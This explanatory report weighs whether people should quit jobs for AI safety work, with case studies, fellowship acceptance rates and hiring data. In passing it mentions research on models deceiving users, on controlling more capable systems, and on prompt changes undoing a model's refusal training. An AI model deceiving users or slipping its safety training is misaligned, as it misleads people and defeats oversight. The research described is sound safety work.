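# Whether to quit your job to work on AI safety

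## Who leaves a job for AI safety, and the case for doing so

AI safety is technical, policy and support work that aims to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. Researchers in the field study how AI models reach their answers, test whether models deceive their users, and look for ways to control systems more capable than the people supervising them. Others draft regulation, advise governments, or do the hiring and accounting that any organisation needs. They work for AI companies, nonprofits, universities, think tanks and governments. At Google DeepMind, for instance, Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe their AGI Safety and Alignment Team as the main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.)

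Many people who move into AI safety from another line of work come in through a fellowship, a fixed-term training or research programme, usually with a mentor and often with pay. MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, is one of the best known. Others live on a transition grant, which supports them while they retrain or look for a role.

Much of the public discussion about leaving a job for AI safety takes place on two forums. LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, is about reasoning and AI. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Between 2023 and 2025, many people posted there or on LessWrong that they were quitting to work on AI safety, or asked whether they should. The most prominent source of advice for them is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after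 the number of hours in an average career, which offers a job board, a podcast and free one-to-one advising.

### Four people who moved

Alex Irpan announced in 2024 that, after eight years on the robotics team at Google DeepMind, he had moved to the company's safety team. Because he kept the same employer, he had no gap in salary to cover. His reasons included restlessness (he had outlasted three managers) and a long-standing interest in how software agents choose their actions. He also put the odds of AI "wrecking everything" at around 2%, which he thought high enough to deserve attention. The move meant giving up his specialisation in robotics. An acquaintance had argued that research rewards specialists and that robotics gave them an edge over people in general machine learning. Irpan agreed, but bet that part of his experience would carry over. He has since co-written research with DeepMind's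 safety staff on how small changes to a prompt can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Adam Shai left experimental neuroscience after more than a decade, most recently at Stanford, where he had been aiming for a professorship. In an interview with Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, he described training rats, recording their neurons, and believing he partly understood how intelligence works, until ChatGPT came out and his intuitions failed. He was supported first by a Lightspeed Grant and then by an affiliateship at PIBBSS, a research organisation that backs people from other sciences. He credits both in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), a post on the structure that language models build internally as they predict text. According to PIBBSS (2024), the post was the year's most upvoted research post on LessWrong.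 Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers then founded a research organisation, Simplex, which had a seed donation and $30,000 in promised grants while it awaited a decision on a larger application. The Astera Institute later funded it, and MATS lists both founders as mentors.

A year after quitting, Shai wrote that the move had been emotionally hard. He had thought of himself as a neuroscientist for most of his adult life, and he did not know whether he could support his family. He also wished he had left sooner, as the safety researcher Neel Nanda had urged him to. His regret is somewhat weaker evidence for leaving early because his first project in the new field went extremely well.

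In 2024, the engineer who blogs as z0u left a job because it was too hard to fit study around work. z0u planned to spend a few months, presumably living on savings, on technical self-study and a course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety, and hoped to then find work in the field. After three sessions of the course, z0u's estimate of the chance of catastrophe had risen from 10% to 50%. At ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Fraser and Wielopolski presented *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. The paper describes a way to fix during training where a network stores a chosen concept, so that someone can suppress or remove it afterwards. Fraser, who published a demo as z0u and recalls starting this research "with little background", is probably the same engineer. If so, the break led to research good enough for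 a major conference within two years. It may not have led to a salary, because both researchers gave their affiliation as "independent".

The longest search was by an urban-planning consultant who began in 2023, aged 57, and had last applied for a job in 1994. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, applications and contract work, and had held about 140 one-to-one conversations. In the first four months of 2025 he reviewed 73 openings, applied for 27, took seven work tests and interviewed with five organisations. The work tests took 27 hours and paid $1,510. Including the 24 applications he sent in 2024, he made 51 and counted 50 rejections. In June 2025 he became operations director of MATS.

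He was able to do this because he kept his consulting job at a reduced workload, was a year from being able to retire, had his family's support and had no deadline. A commenter told him he would do more good by earning to give, which means keeping the well-paid job and donating part of the income. He conceded that this might be right but said he was not ready to be fully rational or selfless about it; he was somewhat burnt out and wanted to do the work himself. He also noticed that he'd had the skills MATS hired him for before he started. The two years had added knowledge of the field and referees whom people in it trusted.

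Of the four, then, only the engineer clearly resigned with nothing lined up.

### Todd's argument of April 2025

The fullest short case for moving comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. On 29 April 2025 Todd posted it to his newsletter as "Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?", and it also stands on his organisation's site as 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* (2025). It has six premises:

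1. AI that speeds up science or automates many jobs could plausibly exist by 2030.
2. The effect on society could be explosive, with perhaps a century of technological progress in ten years.
3. Such a change would bring enormous dangers: war between great powers, new weapons of mass destruction, power in very few hands, loss of human control.
4. Fewer than 10,000 people work full-time on reducing these risks.
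5. There are more and more concrete jobs, and newcomers can get into them quickly.
6. The next five years are the critical ones.

Todd concludes that if someone can find a role that fits them and helps with these risks, it is probably the highest-impact thing they can do. He makes exceptions for people who can't make a large change now, who are a far better fit for something else, who find the arguments unconvincing, or who think it is too uncertain how to help.

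The first three premises concern whether the problem is serious. A reader who rejects them has no reason to quit over AI, and for one who accepts them, the decision depends on the remaining premises.

The headcount is an insider's estimate. When a reader asked whether anyone had analysed it, Todd replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned estimates from a superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) but that these were unpublished. He was confident from knowing the organisations that the number working on misalignment, AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, was "thousands rather than tens of thousands". That is probably right, but it is harder to show that one more person would help a lot. That inference relies on diminishing returns, the idea that a small field still has good projects nobody has taken on. But people who want to do this work need salaries and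 managers' time, which may be scarcer than willing people. Ang (2026) puts the community around BlueDot's courses at more than 8,000 people, about the size of the whole field on Todd's figure. Where a job has several strong applicants, a newcomer's counterfactual impact is only the difference between what they achieve and what the runner-up would have achieved in the same job.

80,000 Hours pointed to a list of more than 30 organisations and over 300 open positions, many of them well paid and many not technical. Todd thinks people can enter the field quickly because it was tiny until recently, so few people have deep expertise in it. He estimates that it is "often possible" to find a job after about 100 hours of reading and conversation, and that someone quantitative can reach the technical frontier in under a year. His longer summary for 80,000 Hours, *Why AGI could be here soon and what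 you can do*, gives a range of 20 to 200 hours for people who already have some work experience. Those at the start of a career will in most cases need to build skills for one to three years first. The 100 hours are therefore for learning about the field, by someone who already has a skill that some organisation wants. Even people with experience can need far longer. The planning consultant had thirty years of leadership behind him and had not yet found a job after 740 hours.

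The sixth premise is about timing. Todd argues that AI has advanced because companies have multiplied the computing power and the number of researchers they devote to it, and that they can't keep doing so at the present rate much beyond 2028 to 2032. Either AGI arrives before then, in his view, or progress slows considerably. Switching soon is therefore a good bet in either case, because if AGI arrives soon you will already be working on safety, and if it doesn't "you'll have time to return to your previous path".

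It would be easy to read this as advice to drop everything. Todd's summary rejects that reading. Unusually good opportunities would continue for one to ten years after AGI, he writes, so people should plan over a period of 4 to 15 years, and a year spent becoming 30% more productive is "probably a good deal". The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the year of preparation produces nothing in itself. Over *T* years, starting at once yields *T* units of work and preparing first yields 1.3 × (*T* − 1), so preparation wins once *T* exceeds about 4.3 years, which covers nearly all of his range. (If early years count for more than later ones, the threshold rises.)

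### What changed by May 2026

Todd's essay came out as his organisation, 80,000 Hours, was narrowing its work. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that 80,000 Hours would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI, and would do little or no research into careers in unrelated areas. The organisation called this a bet that might not work out, and said it still did not think everyone who wants an impactful career should work on AI. When a reader asked about career-altering advice that keeps changing, Todd answered that 80,000 Hours had, if anything, been too slow to emphasise AI after ChatGPT.

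Until January 2026, the announcement referred to "AGI by 2030". It now refers to AGI within the next decade, and 80,000 Hours explains that it considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a majority of the probability. This makes the sixth premise somewhat less urgent. If AGI is most likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, someone who stays in a job through 2027 to save money and test their fit misses much less than the original essay implied.

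In 2026, Todd saw reasons both to act soon and to build skills first. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded on 7 May, he reported that forecasters with good records saw a 10% chance of AI research being automated that year, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic put it at 60% by the end of 2028. He then described three scenarios. In the first, the people at the leading companies are right and AGI comes between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay an automated AI researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods run out and progress stalls, possibly for decades. In the full 80,000 Hours transcript, Todd advises most people against acting as if only the next three years counted. He thinks someone with ten years in government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so young people should lean towards the second scenario and build skills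 for it. Established people have less to gain from waiting and can aim at the first.

He still believes that people can make dramatic changes of career "in a matter of months", but he now says that many of the jobs are very competitive. He suggests that people who get no offers spend one or two years learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or in another cause. They could also contribute without changing jobs, by donating, explaining the issue to others or building political support. His example for donors was METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR had told him that it had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two of them in the next quarter.

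### The three-month pivot

An adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken with hundreds of would-be entrants goes further than Todd and thinks that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months. The adviser suggests starting with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, until you could talk with someone at a conference for half an hour and convince them that you understand the main problems and a few possible solutions. The next step is to run small experiments, each taking a weekend or a few evenings, to find out what you are good at and can stand doing. The adviser also recommends applying early, with perhaps a quarter of applications going to dream jobs, half to your main target and the rest to safer jobs that teach a skill. Meanwhile, you would talk to as many people in the field as possible and publish your work so that employers can judge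 it.

The adviser and Todd both argue for changing careers, but the steps they describe let an employee keep their job until an offer comes. The adviser suggests reading for thirty minutes a day, over morning coffee or on the commute, and warns against frenzied weekends. Todd's 100 hours would fit into ten weeks of evenings and weekends.

There is less evidence for the three months than for the steps. In a survey of almost 40 AI safety organisations, respondents strongly urged applicants to show their work in public. 80,000 Hours itself hired a man it had noticed because he had built a careers platform for the field on his own initiative. Almost everyone the adviser counselled who found a job had followed these steps, some of them a few months after insisting they had nothing to offer.

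That last observation gives the share of successful people who followed the steps, but someone deciding whether to try needs the share of people following the steps who succeeded. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 advised people follow the steps and 90 of those find work, as do 5 of the 100 who don't follow them. About 95% of the successful people then followed the steps, though following them gave a one-in-ten chance of finding work. The adviser publishes no count of those who tried and failed, so the true chance could be far better than that, or worse. People also have to apply for the advising, so those who receive it are probably keener and better prepared than the average reader of a forum post.

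*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a failed attempt by someone who did much of what the advisers recommend. They worked through a machine-learning course during a master's degree in international affairs and talked to anyone in the Canadian government who would listen. They also sent a senior official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks and adapted them for a public website. They then got a government internship, which gave them access to internal vacancies, and applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, but the career switch still failed. Neither this case nor the adviser's successes can establish a success rate, but the case makes it hard to believe that people who miss out simply skipped a step. The four accounts above have the same bias as the adviser's clients, since people who quietly return to their old work rarely leave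 a record of their attempt.

### Going back

Todd's claim that people can return is important because it makes the bet look low-risk. He says on 80,000 Hours that five years spent learning about AI "most likely won't set you back", partly because many jobs in the field pay well or lead to well-paid alternatives. That seems fair for a software engineer in a healthy job market, and even more so for Irpan, who could ask for a transfer.

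Academics face a different risk because they may not be able to return. Universities offer few tenure-track posts in theoretical physics, and a physicist who comes back after five years of publishing on neural networks competes with people who spent those years on physics. According to Simplex, Riechers turned down one of these posts to work on AI safety full-time. Shai also gave up an academic career. Another neuroscientist, who had moved to AI in 2015, told Shai they still hoped to go back someday if the arrival of AGI goes well.

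Todd presents returning to previous work as a fallback if AI progresses slowly, for someone who has found a safety role and spent some years in it. Many who resign instead run the risk that AI moves fast and they never get a role. Those who don't get one go back after six or twelve months with less money and no new employer, and the case for the move doesn't cover how that return goes.

They may also return to a worse job market. Todd told 80,000 Hours that unemployment of something like 10% "could be quite likely" because change would be so fast. He expects partial automation to raise pay and hiring in many jobs first, and many organisations to employ fewer people on routine white-collar work. This would affect people who kept their jobs too, so it is only partly a reason not to leave. But an employer who is cutting back can stop hiring well before laying anyone off, and someone who had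 resigned would be applying from outside.

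## The warning that applicants far outnumber places

A LessWrong author who posts as Prometheus had meant to work on AI since 2015 and studied computer science for that purpose. In autumn 2022 Prometheus quit a job in cybersecurity, accepted a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and set aside a year to learn alignment research. ChatGPT came out two months later. About a year after that, organisations that rejected Prometheus typically reported 400 to 700 applications per job, from which Prometheus calculated a 0.25% chance of being hired at best.

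Prometheus had done temporary work for an underfunded organisation and reached final interviews at large AI companies, so success always seemed close. That made it hard to tell sensible persistence from a slide into permanent unemployment. If AI kept improving, the old jobs in software and security might not come back. Since other talented people would fill the safety jobs anyway, Prometheus no longer thought the importance of the work was much of a reason to compete for it.

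The news that persuades one person to leave a job for AI safety persuades thousands of others at about the same time, and they apply faster than organisations can create jobs. Someone who has already resigned has to live on savings while waiting for one.

### The advice to build skills elsewhere

One commenter told Prometheus that safety was "too crowded and still not very tractable". The commenter advised most junior people who wanted technical work to take a job in ordinary AI development, preferably building applications. The commenter made exceptions for people who could get an industry safety job or a place at MATS, and for policy roles, many of which seemed uncrowded. The commenter also advised against working for companies that were trying to build AGI and had poor safety cultures.

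The commenter's main reason was that dangerous AGI seemed at least six years away and safety work would be most valuable shortly before it arrived. On that view, most people would have over half their impact more than five years later, so they should spend the early years getting good at something. Mentors and grants were also scarce in safety, while ordinary AI work gave quicker feedback and taught many of the same skills.

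The commenter also argued that the harm would be small, because about ten times as many people worked on capabilities (making AI more powerful) as on alignment. A year of capabilities work might therefore do a tenth as much harm as a year of alignment work does good, so one year of each would do as much good as 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 years of alignment work. This assumes that the two fields' total effects are about the same size. The argument also favours the detour only for someone who couldn't have spent the first year on safety, since anyone else could have done two years of safety work.

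One person objected that researchers must build the tools for examining a dangerous system before it exists, and that once AI does the research "the die is cast". Someone else answered that people will still have to apply the methods and supervise the automated researchers at that point, so the value of safety work will rise a lot before it falls. The objector also doubted that skills carry over, because little they had learned from research on vision models, apart from general programming, helped with language models.

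Another commenter thought that colleagues change people's beliefs more than people expect, and knew someone who disliked advertising, warmed to it while working at Google, and disliked it again after leaving. This is a serious problem for a plan to return to safety in five years, because the person may no longer want to. Prometheus also got suggestions to work three or four days a week in a normal job and do safety work on the other days, or to go into security for AI companies, where a background in cybersecurity would help.

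The security suggestion has held up well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, late April 2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring in the field, cites an analysis in which nearly half the AI-company positions on the 80,000 Hours job board required information-security skills. Zurek found very few programmes that teach these skills. She is unsure how long this will last now that AI models are good at hacking. The exception for policy has held up less well, at least for people who need a fellowship to get in. A 2025 count found more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for non-researchers, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants.

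### Applications, places and jobs

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to unpublished research by Zurek, who expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026. A commenter familiar with the Future Impact Group, which runs a partly entry-level fellowship, recalled that beginners could get in fairly easily in 2023 and said its acceptance rate is now below 2%. The commenter said that applying alone is not an adequate strategy for most newcomers, and the title of another LessWrong post, "Stop Applying And Get To Work", expresses the same view.

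| Programme | Period | Acceptance rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2022 | 33% | Comment by an organiser |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | 4.3% of those who began; about 7% of those who completed every stage | Comment by an organiser |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 5.7% | Application records |
| SPAR (part-time, remote, unpaid) | Autumn 2025 | About 18% | One applicant's account |
| ERA | 2026 | About 1% | The same applicant's account |

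The best figures are for MATS, where the acceptance rate fell steeply up to 2025 and then stopped falling. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026. Mentors reviewed 804 of those applicants in the final stage and ranked 189 as people they would take.

The number of applicants to MATS probably hardly changed between the summer 2025 cohort and the one a year later, while the number of places rose to 120. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,454 completed applications for what was probably the summer 2025 cohort and 2,210 a year later, but the two numbers probably count different things. MATS's *summer 2025* page gives 98 fellows, which at a 4.3% acceptance rate implies that about 2,300 people began an application. The 2026 figure appears to include everyone who submitted the first stage.

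Pivotal, another research fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Its staff guess that acceptance rates across the field have stayed roughly level for about two years because programmes have grown along with interest. That fits the recent MATS figures, though not FIG's.

Jobs can be just as crowded. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. In another hiring round, which drew more than 1,200 applications, a commenter said that over 800 were nonsense or very low-effort. Serious applicants still face heavy competition. One hiring manager routinely finds at least 20 people per round who look qualified to advance immediately, which would give each about a 5% chance if only one can be hired.

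*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted all 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations advertised through public feeds on 17 June 2026. Four of them (about 6%) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. Only 11 listings gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four. The count leaves out organisations without a public feed and jobs filled through personal contacts, and it covers a single day, whereas the fellowship figure covers a year. Still, if the rest of the field is similar, there are probably too few junior roles for 2,000 junior fellows.

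MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If every programme did as well, 1,500 to 1,900 of this year's fellows would join the field. Todd estimates that the field has fewer than 10,000 people, so it would have to grow by at least 15% in a year to take them all. The real number of recruits is smaller, since some people do two fellowships and others return to a degree or an existing job. MATS is also prestigious, so other programmes probably place a smaller share of their fellows.

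### Why employers report a shortage

Rejected applicants find it strange to read that the field needs more people. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, observed that every new role seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, so the field did not look neglected. A commenter on *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* complained that organisations plead for help and then want none of the thousands of smart people who apply. The commenter has stopped urging suitable friends to apply.

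A shortage of supervisors explains much of this. An organisation with four senior researchers, each able to supervise three people, has room for twelve juniors whether 100 people apply or 1,000. More money doesn't create a thirteenth place until the organisation finds another senior researcher or a junior becomes experienced enough to supervise.

MATS heard this account repeatedly in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Because organisations can't spare time for training, they hire people who can set their own direction and contribute from the start. They rely heavily on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from a researcher they trust. A fellowship lets them watch someone work for several months. Some larger organisations had time to supervise more people but could not get approval for the posts.

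MATS chose the organisations itself and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, so the study can't show how common each problem is. The report also ends by asking for donations. But MATS trains junior researchers, so it has little to gain from reporting that employers struggle to absorb them, which makes the main finding more believable.

Willing mentors are less scarce than this might suggest. MATS had 115 prospective mentors for summer 2025 and used 57, with fewer than two fellows each. For the following winter, it accepted 27% of those who offered to mentor. The field may instead lack mentors whom MATS rates highly, or the money to give each of them a fellow.

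The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code from AI tools, while juniors tend to accept it, and someone later has to rewrite it. For now, technical teams mostly want people who can run experiments quickly on an existing research plan. Most expect that people who can open up new lines of research will become more valuable within two years.

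In governance, the qualification applicants lack is experience of government. The interviewees described technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies exist or how policy gets made, and thought that people mostly learn this by working in government. Some posts also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or residence in Washington or Brussels. Zurek counts roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guesses that they produce several hundred graduates a year. At least a few of these fellowships left places unfilled despite plenty of applications. The evidence on governance is limited, because MATS did fewer interviews about it and Zurek found almost no recent public information.

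In this field, a "generalist" is someone who does work such as operations, communications or programme management. Generalist openings also attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations, as far as Zurek could tell from anecdotes. Employers want senior people who already know the field, and few programmes produce them. An organisation that can't find a capable head of operations may be unable to hire more researchers.

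Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes trying to enter the field in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. She spent six months treating her paid work as a side project, twice as long as the 80,000 Hours adviser thinks a whole pivot can take. She redesigned an events page for one AI safety organisation and rebuilt the website of another, both unpaid. Career advisers and people at a conference told her the field needed her skills, but by June she had promising leads and no contract. She worried that people now had to work unpaid to get in, and that those who care about the cause are easy to exploit.

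One commenter replied that if demand for generalists were really huge, nobody would have to work for months without pay, and that employers should at least say "highly skilled generalists". Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, asked how to say that in an advertisement. He said that calling the job "senior" puts off talented young people, and that asking for people who can do a certain task mostly tests their confidence. Referrals from trusted contacts work better, he said, but then he never hires outside his own circle.

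People with long experience in other fields also find it hard to get hired. In interviews with 18 professionals trying to move into AI safety, one described a hiring process with eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, and others reported that some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Employers in this field who say they can't find people often mean people who need little supervision and whom someone they trust can vouch for, so a newcomer probably shouldn't take such a statement as a reason to resign.

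### An acceptance rate is not a personal chance

Most people apply more than once, so their chance of eventually getting a place is higher than a 3% acceptance rate suggests. If someone's chance is 3% each time and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten applications is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

The results aren't independent, because the same person sends all ten applications and programmes look for similar things. Suppose one applicant in ten has a 25% chance at each programme and the other nine have about 0.6% each, which still averages 3%. After ten applications, the strong applicant has a 94% chance of getting in somewhere and each of the others has about 5%. The average across the group is 14%, compared with 26% if the results were independent.

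Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* says that readers' chances may be well above the base rate, particularly if they resemble past fellows. A discouraged applicant replied that, by the same reasoning, a few exceptional people probably have a good chance and most have almost none. Both can be right, but applicants usually don't know which group they belong to.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-timers. Part of the gap may come from practice, and part from weaker applicants giving up after one rejection. MATS's overview of its selection (2026) also shows that, even among applicants who reached the final stage, mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths.

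Selection is also noisy. In three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but were unrelated to mentors' ratings. One rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone would be bad at the work, and a second programme may well accept them. A student who applied to seven programmes for 2025 and 2026 got offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra but was rejected by MATS. If everyone had the average chance of admission and the results were independent, about one applicant in 550 would get into both SPAR and ERA.

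Nobody publishes the share of applicants who get a place at one or more programmes in a given year. It must be higher than the acceptance rate at a typical programme. For example, if each person applies to five programmes and every programme accepts 3% of its applicants, there are 15 offers for every 100 people, though some people will receive more than one.

One forum user has asked programmes to state the odds on their application forms, such as "Only 10 out of 300 last year got selected", so that people don't rely too heavily on a few applications. Pivotal and MATS have partly done this. It would help more if programmes also told rejected applicants how close they came to being accepted. A review of rejection letters from more than 20 organisations in 2026 found that almost all advised people to reapply, and a few offered little else. MATS and some others adapt their letters to the stage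 an applicant reached, and ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions.

### Whether hiring will expand soon

In another thread, one EA Forum user accepted that jobs were hard to get but expected this to change fast, as more money arrived and people founded new organisations. The user added that time spent learning machine learning would not be wasted, because other employers want it too. A second user predicted that growth would be "slow and painful rather than easy and fast", mostly regardless of funding, and expected the same of new organisations.

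Demand did rise in 2026. In August, De Santis reported in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that the headhunting service had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter, and that employers had contacted about three times as many of its recommended candidates as usual. But the service has a database of more than 16,000 people and has helped to place just over 40 of them since 2025. Employers also hired people from outside the database, who made up about half of those eventually hired for these roles. Even so, the number of searches is much better evidence that employers were interested in hiring than that they hired many people.

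The money may arrive later than applicants hope. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November IPO price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their own shares until spring 2027. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and revocable. Their value also moves with the share price, and much of the money may go to other causes, such as global health.

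Existing funders are expanding too. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The OpenAI Foundation was hiring for 15 roles on 1 November, but Manifund notes that the foundation offered no way to apply for AI safety funding and still had not listed the grants it described in June as nearly final. Funders also need people to choose grants, and by one estimate from this year there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

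So far, funding has grown as the optimist expected, but hiring has been slow, as the pessimist expected. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a reason to expect both to continue. Coefficient Giving, which published it, wants to spend more now because organisations need "calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans". Someone who resigned in December 2026 with six months of savings would run out of money at about the time Anthropic's employees could start to donate, and before most of the organisations those employees might fund had advertised a job.

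## Testing fit before resigning, and how much savings to hold

Someone who keeps their job can wait for those vacancies without spending savings. They can try some of the work in the evenings, find out whether they are good at it, and resign only once they have an offer, a grant or good evidence that one is close. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, took roughly this position in the Cold Takes post *Jobs that can help with the most important century*. He thought it better to stay out of AI jobs while building skills than to rush into one that fits poorly. He suggested that people who weren't ready to switch could meet those doing jobs they might want and ask how they spend their days. He also thought it worth a lot of effort to become financially, psychologically and socially ready to change jobs later.

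### Tests that fit around a job

A part-time course is the cheapest way to test fit before resigning. For technical research, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* suggests trying Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability first, then some deep learning and AI safety. Finishing a course and wanting to continue shows interest but not much about ability, since thousands of others have finished similar courses. Disliking the course is also weak evidence about fit, because people often start to enjoy a subject only once they are competent at it. Being rejected from a course means little too. BlueDot rejected one research engineer who later taught its material at a university and then got a job there.

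The next step is a small project. One LessWrong commenter estimates that most people can find four to eight hours a week alongside a job. BlueDot Impact's *I'm an experienced SWE*, written for software engineers, suggests replicating a paper and changing one variable, or checking whether a safety technique that works on one company's model also works on another's. Finishing and publishing such a project shows that a person can get messy research code to run and explain the results. An abandoned project is harder to interpret, because the cause may have been the topic or tiredness after work.

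Employers have described harder versions. Google DeepMind's safety team once said that it would probably want to interview anyone with matching interests who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic described a similar test, which was to add a complex new feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug, within a few weeks. These tests are useful because employers chose them, but they date from around 2023. AI now writes much of the code, so a working replication is weaker evidence of skill, and the candidate's explanation of what they tried and why probably matters more.

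When you volunteer for an existing organisation, someone there needs the result of your work. Thanks and more unpaid tasks are only mild encouragement, since the organisation only has to supervise free help. An offer to pay for the next piece of work is much better evidence. Not getting an offer is ambiguous, because the organisation may like your work but have no budget for it. This may have happened to Marais, the web designer who had no contract after six months.

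In a part-time mentored programme such as SPAR, an experienced researcher watches a participant work over a whole project. Applications to MATS predicted mentors' later ratings poorly, so a mentor's opinion at the end probably reflects a lot that no application could have shown. A participant can ask outright whether the mentor would hire them. The answer is still one person's view of one project, and 80,000 Hours warns that some people in the field will think your work is useless whatever you do.

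A few real applications also test whether anyone will pay you to do the work. *Don't think, just apply (usually)* recommends about 20 a year for people looking for work and about five for people who think they probably aren't. Its reasoning is that applicants only have to decide whether to spend time on the next stage, and can decide whether to accept a job once they have an offer. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an older account, describes seven to eight weeks of full-time work on 20 applications, none of which led to an offer. That is about 15 hours per application, so five a year would take around 75 hours.

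*Always think, never apply* satirises people who study for years without applying, and people who conclude from one rejection that everyone will reject them. In the earlier example, where one applicant in ten is strong, someone who doesn't know which kind they are starts with a 10% chance of being strong. One rejection lowers that to 8%, and five in a row lower it to about 3%, while a single offer raises it to 83%. In a very selective process, an acceptance is much stronger evidence than a rejection, though repeated rejections add up. Reaching an interview is also a better sign than being rejected at the first form.

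The last test is to apply for a transition grant before resigning. Coefficient Giving funds self-study, unpaid internships and career exploration, and accepts applications from any country with no fixed deadline. A grant shows that someone whose job is to compare candidates thought the applicant worth funding. A refusal is weaker evidence, particularly when it comes without reasons, as it did for a former AI researcher at Huawei who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund.

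A grant doesn't make resigning safe. One forum user advised against quitting on one year of promised funding from Coefficient Giving, because career changes usually take longer and the second year may come with conditions. The user suggested negotiating for two or three years and discounting any informal assurance of more. Grant decisions can also be slow. In *Uncommon career advice*, the founder of a project that had closed complained of not knowing when a decision would come, and heard from people who had received grants more than once and still quit their work.

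### Working unpaid instead of applying

*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, published on LessWrong in November 2025, is the best-known argument for doing the work before anyone hires you. Its author began moving into AI safety full-time in March of that year and spent about seven months mostly applying for jobs and fellowships. The author found this discouraging and came to think that applying rewards people for practising how to look competent instead of becoming competent.

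The alternative is to choose the risk you most want to reduce and the one to three most promising ways of reducing it. You then find out who is already working on those and write to them with a specific offer of help. The author thinks people who want to get things done are "unlikely to refuse" if you seem reliable and offer your time for free.

The advice is for people who have short timelines (they believe AI able to do most human work will arrive within a few years), have repeatedly failed to get a position, can motivate themselves, and have enough of a financial safety net. In the comments, the author mentions having started after graduating, so the post describes someone who stopped applying for positions rather than someone who gave up a salary. The author also had support from the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap food and lodging to people working on such projects.

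Several people agreed from experience. Plex, who had encouraged the author to write the post, would rather take on someone who has spent months trying to build useful things, even unsuccessfully, than someone who has spent them on applications. Plex once handed Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs a large directory of resources for the field, to a volunteer who had been helping competently. Another commenter knew of someone who began as a volunteer on an educational site and now works at Redwood Research. Because these are successes that people remembered, they show that volunteering can lead to a larger role, but not how often it does. A third commenter, who favoured writing directly to possible mentors, expected most such messages to fail too, and noted that individual mentors generally can't pay.

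Choosing what to work on was harder than the post made it sound. One reader found the field too overwhelming to have a preference. Another spent a long time trying to calculate the best option before noticing that not specialising was doing more damage than a wrong choice would. That reader suggested listing five candidates and rolling dice. The author took about two months to decide to work on an international treaty setting limits for AI.

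The most serious replies were about money. One commenter, who supported the post, had seen people pressured to quit jobs or degrees and made to feel uncommitted if they refused, even though quitting would have put their whole family in financial trouble. This commenter thought people with children to support or large student loans should keep their jobs and give research what time they can. Another advised people who have dependants, or who have no family or state support to fall back on, to focus on earning, then either save enough to fund themselves or donate about 10% to support someone else. A third warned that living without a salary also makes it hard to find a partner if you want a family later.

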